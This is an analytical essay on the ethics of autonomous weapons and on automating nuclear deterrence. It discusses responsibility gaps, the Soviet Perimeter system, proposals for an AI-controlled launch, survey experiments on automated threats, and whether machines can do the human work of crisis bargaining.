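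Heller defends the same conclusion by arguing that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts as intended. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened and biased. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone. If machines identified people more reliably, they could prevent many of these deaths without any capacity for moral judgment.

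Heller is right about the idealised soldier, but his argument depends partly on an idealised machine. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a Chinese system that classified photographs of consumer products with 94.78 per cent accuracy. It made about one error in every 19 pictures, and nobody was trying to hide the products. Recognition software has improved since, but a fair test would use soldiers in camouflage and civilians running for cover.

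Arkin and Heller also say little about a third option, a robot that a human operates remotely. It too can wait at the checkpoint, since its operator is safe. Olsthoorn suggests that distant pilots may feel less frustration, peer pressure and desire for revenge than troops on the battlefield. Riesen accepts that remotely operated machines would also make non-lethal force easier to use, because trying to disable an enemy instead of killing him would risk only hardware. Much of the moral gain therefore comes from removing the soldier from the battlefield. Removing the operator's judgment as well adds speed, freedom from the radio link, and any advantage the software has over a rested operator with the same sensors. None of these authors measures that last advantage.

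### Objections that better machines could answer

One objection is that machines will attack the wrong people. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) gives examples of why targets are hard to identify. A machine must tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, but even a rifle doesn't prove that its carrier is a fighter, because in some countries other men carry rifles as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and standing in a playground. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, may look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow writes that judging such cases would take human-level general intelligence.

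Sparrow accepts, however, that the problem is much smaller in some settings. Submarines rarely carry civilians, and military aircraft and tanks look different from civilian vehicles on radar and infrared sensors. He thinks machines might identify such targets more reliably than people do if the fighting is confined to a limited area. His doubts concern fighting in cities and against insurgents, and they would weaken as the software improved.

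Sparrow also questions whether doing better than soldiers is good enough. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard for deliberate or negligent killing of civilians should be perfection. That is reasonable for judging one soldier's conduct, but less helpful to a commander who must choose between soldiers and machines, knowing that both will make mistakes. If machines would kill two civilians for every ten fighters and soldiers would kill three, a commander who rejects the machines as imperfect adds one civilian death for every ten fighters killed.

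Another objection is that protecting soldiers can shift the danger to civilians, which the sociologist Martin Shaw calls "risk transfer". In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where they were easier to shoot down. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must try to avoid killing civilians even if this puts them at more risk. Olsthoorn replies that drones can remove the trade-off, since an aircraft with nobody aboard can fly low and slowly enough for its operators to see who is below.

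Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, work out when such a transfer would be fair. They imagine 20 million people, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 can expect to die. A government could change those odds in several ways:

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
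| Protect most people and endanger the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely and the rest partly | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| Share the larger gain equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Endangering one million people saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is unfair to those people, who become five times as likely to die as before. Protecting half the population completely benefits everyone, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work like this. Soldiers who stay at home face no risk, and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from a human army. Sharing the gain equally would be fairer still, but it isn't possible here. Simpson and Müller therefore allow such weapons if they endanger civilians less than an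 all-human force would, and as little as the technology permits.

The second condition would require a state that has robots both with and without human operators to use the ones with operators if they would kill fewer civilians. Whether the first condition is met depends on how often a state uses force. Olsthoorn notes that states use drones for killings in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where they would not have sent piloted aircraft. If a new weapon halves the risk to civilians in each strike but the state carries out three times as many strikes, the total risk rises by half. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that states will start wars more readily when fewer people die in them, but he thinks it also applies to most modern weapons.

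One question is whether drone strikes are justified if civilians consent to them. The scholar Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives haven't freely consented to either.

### Objections that would remain

Greater accuracy would not settle who is responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers could not predict what a system that learns from experience would do. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The machine can't suffer,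 so nobody can punish it. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but can't bear full responsibility.

Simpson and Müller use the comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligent, and so is a general who launches an unreliable machine. Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap in responsibility. If a bridge meets a sensible safety standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, if regulators reasonably accept a weapon that kills one civilian for every 100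 fighters, perhaps nobody is to blame for that civilian's death.

Other replies rely on military organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing take "blank check" responsibility. A state could write such a rule into law so that a court always had someone to try. Sparrow's concern about fairness would remain, since that person might answer for an act they could neither foresee nor prevent. Better machines would make such cases rarer but no easier to judge. However, Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that make their own choices. In 2007 he thought existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons, whose users are responsible for them.

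Accuracy also does little to answer the objection from human dignity. On this view, even an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed has a claim to be killed only by someone able to understand what a life is. A machine can't understand this, so it wrongs the soldier even if it picks the right target and kills painlessly. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called such a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality". Sparrow bases a similar argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat each other as persons even in war.

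Heller replies that a machine only carries out the decision of the people who set its targets, as a homing torpedo does when it attacks any submarine within range. He adds that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about its victims either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published response to Sparrow, also calls the moral line between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow concedes that if the robot is only a tool, whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, but he thinks conventions about respect matter enough to justify a ban. Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change as people get used to robots, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

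The dignity objection survives the comparison with bombers, because someone who holds it may conclude that anonymous bombing is wrong too. Heller admits that nobody can disprove it and that people either accept its premises or don't. But even some who accept a version of it think other considerations could outweigh it. Strawser, writing with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, objects that machines cannot act for the right moral reasons, but the three also say that cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might justify using such machines.

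The last objection is that machines cannot show mercy or refuse to fire. Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War who had a German soldier in their sights. He was enjoying the spring day, unaware of them, and they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he could now tell his comrades where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, arguing that a spared soldier may kill others later, and that most modern killing happens at distances where mercy is rare.

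How often soldiers hold back is uncertain. Arkin cites a US Army study in which only 15 per cent of 400 men interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned that result, and Heller cites a figure of about 90 per cent for Vietnam. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, soldiers rarely spare enemies out of mercy.

Soldiers' refusal to kill civilians matters more. Heller argues that soldiers obey criminal orders more often than they refuse them, and points to 20 places where, in 2023, armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. But nobody can count the massacres that leaders never ordered because they doubted their troops would obey. Simpson and Müller leave open a similar objection, that using machines would end the hope of preventing unjust wars by persuading soldiers not to fight. A more accurate machine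 would make this problem worse because it would carry out a criminal order more efficiently.

Heller's answer is to program weapons never to attack anyone they identify as a civilian. Arkin's design would include such rules and require two people to authorise any change to them. This could stop a single officer from ordering a massacre, but it would not stop a government that controls both people, or one that leaves the rules out.

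## The case for automating a threat so that it will be believed

A machine would carry out a threat that a frightened leader would abandon, just as it would carry out a criminal order. Some deterrence theorists consider this an advantage because the opponent can no longer count on the defender backing down. The argument matters most for nuclear weapons, because a leader who uses them against another nuclear power can expect nuclear retaliation. French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

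### Chicken and the cliff edge

The American economist Thomas Schelling used the game of chicken to explain the problem. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than die. One driver then pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window. She wins by giving up her ability to swerve, because the other driver now has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees her throw the wheel away and still has time to turn.

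Schelling's other device gives up less control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But she can move toward the edge, making a slip more likely with each step, and her partner may give in before she falls. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is the idea behind brinkmanship, in which a state presses an opponent by deliberately raising their shared risk of disaster. The state has to be willing to run some risk of nuclear war, but not to start one.

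States can raise that risk by keeping missiles on high alert or by letting junior commanders fire them. Under either policy, someone still has to choose to launch, and the opponent may expect that person to decide against it. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that automation could remove even that choice. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) quotes their colleague Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

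### What a believable threat is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival wants an island. It gains 10 if the defender yields and loses 190 if the defender punishes it. If p is the chance of punishment, the rival can expect

10(1 − p) − 190p

from an attack. This is positive as long as p is below 10/(10 + 190), or 5 per cent. The rival thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the defender's leader would really carry out the threat. An attack is then worth 9.6 minus 7.6, or 2, so it attacks. Now the defender hands the decision to a machine, and the rival's estimate rises to 90 per cent. An attack is worth minus 170, and the rival stays at home.

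If the leader would otherwise have conceded the island, which is worth 10 to the defender, automation prevents a loss of 10. But the machine might also launch by mistake, and the defender would then lose 1,000. Automation is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

That 1 per cent has to cover the whole time the machine is switched on. If the risk of an accident is one in 1,000 each week, the total risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten weeks. The 1 per cent must also include the risk that the rival attacks anyway, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the machine or because a local commander acts without orders. In that case, the machine would probably start a war that a human would have avoided by conceding. If the war is also a loss of 1,000 for the defender, a chance of just over 1 per cent that the rival attacks anyway cancels the gain,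 even if the machine never malfunctions.

The numbers also show why Schelling was interested in leaving something to chance. The rival is deterred if it expects more than a 5 per cent chance of punishment, so 90 per cent is far more than the defender needs. A machine that launched at random in 6 per cent of cases would also deter this rival, and would do much less harm on average if the rival attacked anyway. The defender would gain from using such a machine as long as the chance of being attacked stayed below 14 per cent.

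A defender with more to lose can justify more risk. If the leader would otherwise have conceded something worth 500, automation would be the better choice at any accident risk below 50 per cent. A government that is losing a war, or that expects to fall if it loses, might well believe it has that much to lose.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine, though for a somewhat different reason. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Decapitation meant a sudden strike on Moscow that could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. The Soviet leaders worried that they might be dead, whereas the leader in the example is alive but would rather concede.

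Their engineers' answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build it:

1. The system lay half dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis.
2. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
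3. If it detected one, it checked whether the communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, the decision stayed with the leadership.
4. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

If the people in the bunker decided to launch, command rockets would take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles, whose crews might be dead. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says the system entered service in 1985 and that three officers staffed the bunker.

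On this account a human was still in the loop, though he would have had little information beyond sensor readings and a dead telephone line. Some former commanders of the Soviet missile forces remembered it differently. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of those forces, who said that the sensors would set off the command rockets directly, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, told the same researchers that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger but stopped work on it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin.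 The question is still open, and it matters here because only Korobushin's version would have removed the last human from the launch decision.

Korobushin and Thompson's sources agree that the system stayed off except in a crisis, which limits the time in which an accident can happen. But a crisis can last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who sat in on Korobushin's interview, said that his department had treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. RAND, an American research institute, modelled how a nuclear war could start inadvertently and treated a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main paths, along with a false alarm from an early warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

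Yarynich told Thompson that the system was also meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. According to Korobushin's figures, satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar could confirm it about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Leaders who expected to lose their missiles and their lives would have had to decide within those 14 minutes whether to launch, on evidence that might be wrong. In 1983, for example, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning to be false. With Perimeter switched on, the leaders could wait to see whether anything exploded. In this role automation gave people more time to think, and it worked without the Americans knowing about it.

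It is uncertain how much the Americans knew. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described the system to him. But Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, write that Washington did learn of Perimeter, and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. They also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

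### The call for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, wrote about Perimeter because they thought the United States might need something similar. Their argument is about how long a president has to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach America. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might give six minutes of warning. Low-flying cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar could destroy parts of the command network before anyone noticed them.

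Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list and order it. Unlike Perimeter, which waited for explosions and a dead telephone line, the American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative. They offered AI as one of four options, alongside building missiles that could survive a first strike, preparing to strike first on good intelligence, and stationing American missiles close enough to rivals that they too would have only minutes to respond. They said the choice among these was not their main concern. They also admitted that AI has often failed, and that a program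 can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as one learned the board game Go.

The six-minute figure applies only to missiles launched from fairly close by, since a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in that time. A larger problem is that the proposal relies on early warning systems, which gave several false alarms during the Cold War. Perimeter was relatively cautious because it relied on detecting nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. And if the aim is to make retaliation certain, missiles that can survive an attack achieve it without a machine, because a president who can still retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to decide in six minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz's later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), recommends stronger retaliatory forces for this reason. O’Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) replied to Lowther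 and McGiffin within weeks that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

### Testing the idea on voters and MPs

No state has ever threatened another with an automated nuclear launch, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments. Their respondents read a story set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia. In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is switched on. Russia suited the story because of its Perimeter system and because, unlike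 America, Britain, France and China, it has not publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons.

In September 2023, 800 members of the British public took part, about half of them reading each version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human threat. They were also more inclined to back down, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it.

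The wording of that first survey favored the theory, because people who read the automated version were told that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision, although a real system might well include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin, then ran the survey again in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

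They then put the harder wording to 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. Each MP first read a vague warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and then both nuclear threats in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz report these averages:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
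| Reluctance to cross the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. That is a net change of only ten or eleven people, though it is statistically significant. The automated threat seems to have worked better even though the MPs found it no more believable than the human one, which is odd because automation is supposed to work by making threats more believable.

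Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their risk estimate for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something unprecedented. The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because in the island calculation a rival has the same reason to back down whether it is sure the risk is 39 per cent or thinks it could be anywhere around that figure. The second has nothing to do with tying hands, and would weaken once automated threats became familiar.

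An explicit threat may also produce much of the effect without automation. In the first public survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, replacing a vague warning with a non-automated nuclear threat moved responses by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and automation added 0.18. But automation accounts for most of the change in the number who would support crossing the line, so the relative size of the two effects depends on the measure.

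In the first survey, automation raised the public's perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points, but the difference among MPs was too small to be meaningful. A state using the threat might welcome the public's fear because, like the fear of the climber whose partner is edging toward the drop, it can push an opponent to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects "meaningful but modest" and do not want any state to build such a system. Their results are as much a warning about automation as an argument for it, because the country making the threat in the story is the invader. Such a system could equally protect an island's defenders or an army that has just seized the island. The story also assured respondents that the system was switched on, so the surveys measure how people would act if they believed that, not whether a real rival would believe it.

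### Automating the signal instead of the strike

Sawada and colleagues propose a much less dangerous use of automation. A government often doesn't know how much it will care about a future dispute. Before it finds out, it can adopt a rule, in law or in software, that fixes which visible step it will take if it proves resolute and which it will take if it doesn't. When a dispute arises, the rule selects the step and the rival sees it. The government remains free to fight or give way.

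A binding rule can let a state signal its resolve while spending very little. In the earlier example of costly signalling, a resolved state had to spend 45 to keep an island worth 100, because a bluffer would have copied any signal that cost less than 40. Under a binding rule, a bluffer can't copy the signal however much it spends, because it accepted the rule before it knew whether it would want to bluff. The step therefore only has to be visible. If it costs 1 instead of 45, a resolved state that keeps the rival away ends up with 99 instead of 55.

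The meaning of the signal can also reverse. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the state will be resolved. A rule of "mobilise if resolved" would give it an expected loss of 0.8. A rule of "mobilise if unresolved" would give the rival the same information for an expected loss of 0.2, and a resolved state would then show its resolve by not mobilising. In the model, the less likely kind of state always mobilises, much as a smoke alarm sounds for the rare fire. The signal therefore reverses when the chance of resolve passes one half.

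The reversed rule requires an unresolved state to spend money announcing that it will give way. No government would choose to do this at the time, so the rule works only if the government cannot back out of it. A government would have reason to agree to the rule beforehand if being fully believed half the time were worth more to it than being half believed all the time. Sawada and colleagues assume, in effect, that this is so. They show that it holds, for several common assumptions about challengers, when the prize is usually worth a great deal to the challenger compared with the cost of a war. A state whose rivals would be deterred by an even chance of a fight would do better to leave them uncertain.

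Even with such a rule, Fearon's ranking of tying hands above spending money still holds, provided that breaking a promise hurts so much that unresolved governments either won't make it or will fight to keep it. When the penalty is smaller, some governments bluff, and rivals sometimes test a government that is serious. In those cases a binding rule leaves the defender better off and leads to fewer wars. It doesn't make war less likely than ordinary costly signalling does, because both already reveal which states will fight.

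Parts of such a system exist. American DEFCON levels link degrees of threat to planned military steps that rivals can see, and a federal regulation on "graduated mobilization response" lists deterrence among its purposes. Sawada and colleagues imagine a software version that would issue warnings that set off costly preparations, or would use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone.

The system's weak point is its input, because resolve is a judgment in the minds of a few leaders and somebody has to report it to the program. An unresolved government could report that it was resolved. Outside measures, such as a vote in parliament, would make this harder, but politicians who know what a vote will signal may vote to send the signal they want. Sawada and colleagues leave it to future research to study what happens if a government can change its plan or interfere with the algorithm.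 Still, a fault in this system would do far less harm than a fault in one that launches missiles. It would waste some ammunition or, at worst, make a resolved state look weak to a rival and invite an attack.

### Whether a rival would believe in the machine

An automated system kept secret can still cause an accident but can't deter a rival, which is the central joke of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter's designers could accept secrecy because the system was partly meant to calm their own leaders. A state that wants to bind itself in a crisis has to tell its rival, and the rival has good reasons for doubt. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, leaders hate to give up personal control over such decisions, and a state that gains from having the system also gains from pretending to have it. The state is very unlikely to reveal the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.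 Even if it did, the rival couldn't tell whether the real system ran the same code, or whether the leader had a separate off switch.

Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a state could make its claim more believable. It could stage a test, or its leader could stake his reputation on a public statement. The rival's spies might confirm the claim. An autocrat known to distrust his generals might seem especially likely to prefer a machine. All of this would help to show that the machine exists, but would do much less to show that nobody can stop it.

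However, a threat may deter a rival that only partly believes it. In the island example, suppose the rival thinks the leader would reach the off switch in time in nine cases out of ten. The chance of punishment falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent, which is still above the 5 per cent needed to deter the rival. An off switch would also prevent some accidents, so this defender should want one. But this result depends on the rival having much more to lose than to gain. If its possible gain equalled its possible loss, it would attack unless it put the chance of punishment above 50 per cent, so a 9 per cent chance would not deter it.

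Removing the switch creates a different problem, because no one can then delay the launch in case the other side backs down. Suppose NATO aircraft take off for Estonia, and the alliance calls them back after a telephone call from Moscow. Putin could hold fire when he saw them turn round, but a system programmed to launch when it detected them taking off would already have done so. Its designers could program it to wait for aircraft that turn back, but they would have to anticipate every such case, and NATO could use the exceptions to test how far it could go. Schelling's driver faces the same difficulty if her opponent knows the trick. She wins by throwing away her steering wheel only if the other driver still has his, and two drivers who each hope to be first may throw theirs out at the same moment.

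## The case that deterrence is a relation between people

Many scholars think deterrence consists mostly of people reacting to each other, which two drivers who have thrown away their steering wheels can no longer do. A threat works only if it changes what people on the other side expect, so its effect depends on how they interpret an act, how they judge the character of whoever is behind it, how much they fear loss, and whether they can find a way to retreat without humiliation. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved, especially signals to de-escalate.

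Schelling supplied ideas to both camps. He explained why a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel, but much of his work is about how rivals who can still steer avoid a collision.

### Guessing at intentions

Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that "deterrence is about intentions", whereas military planners traditionally study only what an enemy can do. He thought the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no such rockets at the time. He also doubted that Washington could imitate Khrushchev, because a government that has to look responsible can't look impetuous for long.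 Moscow would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance". Even when a government promises automatic retaliation, then, its opponent still has to judge the people who made the promise.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis studied how such guesses go wrong. In *Deterrence and Perception*, he argued that leaders' perceptions differ from reality and from one another's, and that deterrence is likely to misfire unless leaders understand how their counterparts see the world. If a state moves missiles closer to its border, a rival that was planning an attack may give up the plan, but one that was only afraid has a new reason for fear and may respond with missiles of its own.

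The earlier sum for deterrence, in which an opponent attacks if pB > C + qL, leaves this fear out, because it assumes that an opponent who stays at home loses nothing. Let r be the chance, in the opponent's eyes, that the defender will strike first anyway, and V what the opponent would then lose. It now attacks if

pB − C − qL > −rV

In the earlier example, success is worth 100 and is 60 per cent likely, mounting an attack subtracts 20, and punishment subtracts 200. If the opponent puts the chance of punishment at 50 per cent, attacking is worth minus 60, which should be enough to deter it. But if it also sees a 40 per cent chance that not attacking will bring a first strike, which would subtract 200, then not attacking is worth minus 80 and attacking becomes the better option. The defender could make its threat more believable, but the usual ways of doing so, such as putting bombers on alert,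 may also make a first strike look more likely. It could instead reassure the opponent, and the original threat works again once the opponent puts the chance of a first strike below 30 per cent. Jervis (1988) warned of this situation, in which leaders deep in a conflict come to see war as inevitable and strike first to limit the damage.

### A place to stop

Rivals who can't or won't talk openly can still bargain through what they do and what each expects of the other. Schelling (1980) called this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* and tried it out in informal games. In one, two commanders each wanted as much of a map as possible while avoiding a fight. Without communicating, each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a wide gap, the troops would clash. Nearly two-thirds of the players drew their line exactly along a river on the map.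 The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. In another game, 36 of 40 people who had to divide $100 without talking claimed exactly $50.

The river and the even split are focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each player expects the other to choose them. They also give a losing side a place to stop retreating. Troops who have fallen back to the river can make a stand there, and the enemy will expect them to. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent of a prize can come down to 50 and hold firm, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. On this account, governments have a practical reason to save face, because retreating without a recognisable stopping point invites further demands.

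Schelling thought that focal points helped to limit real wars. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. He doubted that they could have tacitly agreed to allow some gas, since each side would have had to guess how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. In Korea the obvious line was between atomic weapons and all others. In Indochina the United States supplied the French with equipment but no troops, a limit that everyone could see.

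People can't find such limits by logic alone. Schelling wrote that "poets may do better than logicians at this game", because the answer depends on imagination, precedent and what the players know about each other. Two programs that rival armed forces had built in secret might not choose the same river as a limit. This needs to be tested by experiment, though, and a program trained on human writing may well choose the limits that people would.

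### What a machine strategist would lack

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, has developed the argument about machines furthest. Payne (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that even nuclear weapons did not change the psychology of strategy, because people still decided whether to use them. He thought AI could change it, because a machine has no body, no evolved emotions and no upbringing in a society.

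Payne observes that people often don't know how much they want something "until the shooting is under way". Wounded pride may make a government fight for an island it had neglected for years. A program following instructions written earlier can miss that change. If its designers programmed it to escalate whenever the state's reputation is in danger, it may do so before anyone can reconsider whether that reputation is worth a war.

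People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Suppose an island is worth 50 to both sides, but people count a loss double. The owner then acts as if 100 were at stake and the challenger as if 50 were. If both know this, the challenger expects the owner to hold out longer, and the existing border becomes easier to defend. Payne thinks AI wouldn't share this bias, and that attackers would benefit. Air University Press, reviewing Payne's book on the subject, draws a related contrast between people, who settle for a result that is good enough, and machines, which look for the best one. An opponent can often satisfy a human strategist with a partial concession.

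Payne has since revised part of this view. In a contribution to Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, he recalls believing that machines would be good at tactics but poor at strategy, because strategy requires a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and intend. He now thinks that even tactical decisions can depend on intention, as when a child soldier reaches for a gun and may be about to surrender it or to fire it, and that language models have begun to show something like a theory of mind. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, Payne describes asking a model whose training data ended in mid-2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Nine times out of ten it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a chance of 60 to 79 per cent, partly because of Vladimir Putin's sensitivity to slights.

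Payne asked only one question, and chose it after the invasion. But it is enough to show that the case for people can't rest on machines being unable to model a mind. It needs another basis, such as the machine having nothing to lose, or the opponent not knowing how to interpret the machine's behavior.

### What this view asks people to do

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that bargaining in a crisis often requires leaders to put themselves in an opponent's place, understand the costs of war that nobody can measure in money or equipment, and slow events down. Together with Schelling's, Jervis's and Payne's arguments, this suggests six tasks for people:

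- Setting the stakes. Somebody has to decide what the dispute is worth, and revise that judgment as it develops.
- Making a threat personal and accountable. A leader who threatens war can lose office over it, or die in it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* favours using AI to explore how crises might unfold, but holds that political responsibility can't be automated.
- Reading ambiguous moves. An explosion may be an attack, a warning or an accident.
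- Giving reassurance. The opponent must believe that it will be safe if it holds back.
- Holding back when the rules call for action.
- Agreeing an ending that each government can defend at home.

We can test this list against two well-documented episodes in which people departed from a rule or plan, by asking what a system that followed it would have done.

### Cuba, October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers wanted an air strike, and Kennedy at first leaned the same way. They argued in secret for most of a week. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, said that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, compared anything less than an attack to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Payne cites both as examples of how leaders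 use history to make sense of a confusing situation.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade. American warships would stop vessels carrying weapons to Cuba, and Khrushchev would have to decide whether his ships turned back or forced a fight. Schelling recommends leaving the opponent this "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. No standing rule required an air strike, so a rule-following system would have had no instruction to carry out at this stage. A system with orders to destroy the missiles before they became usable would probably have proposed a strike, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed one too. Having time to argue and a president willing to overrule the military mattered more here than simply having people involved.

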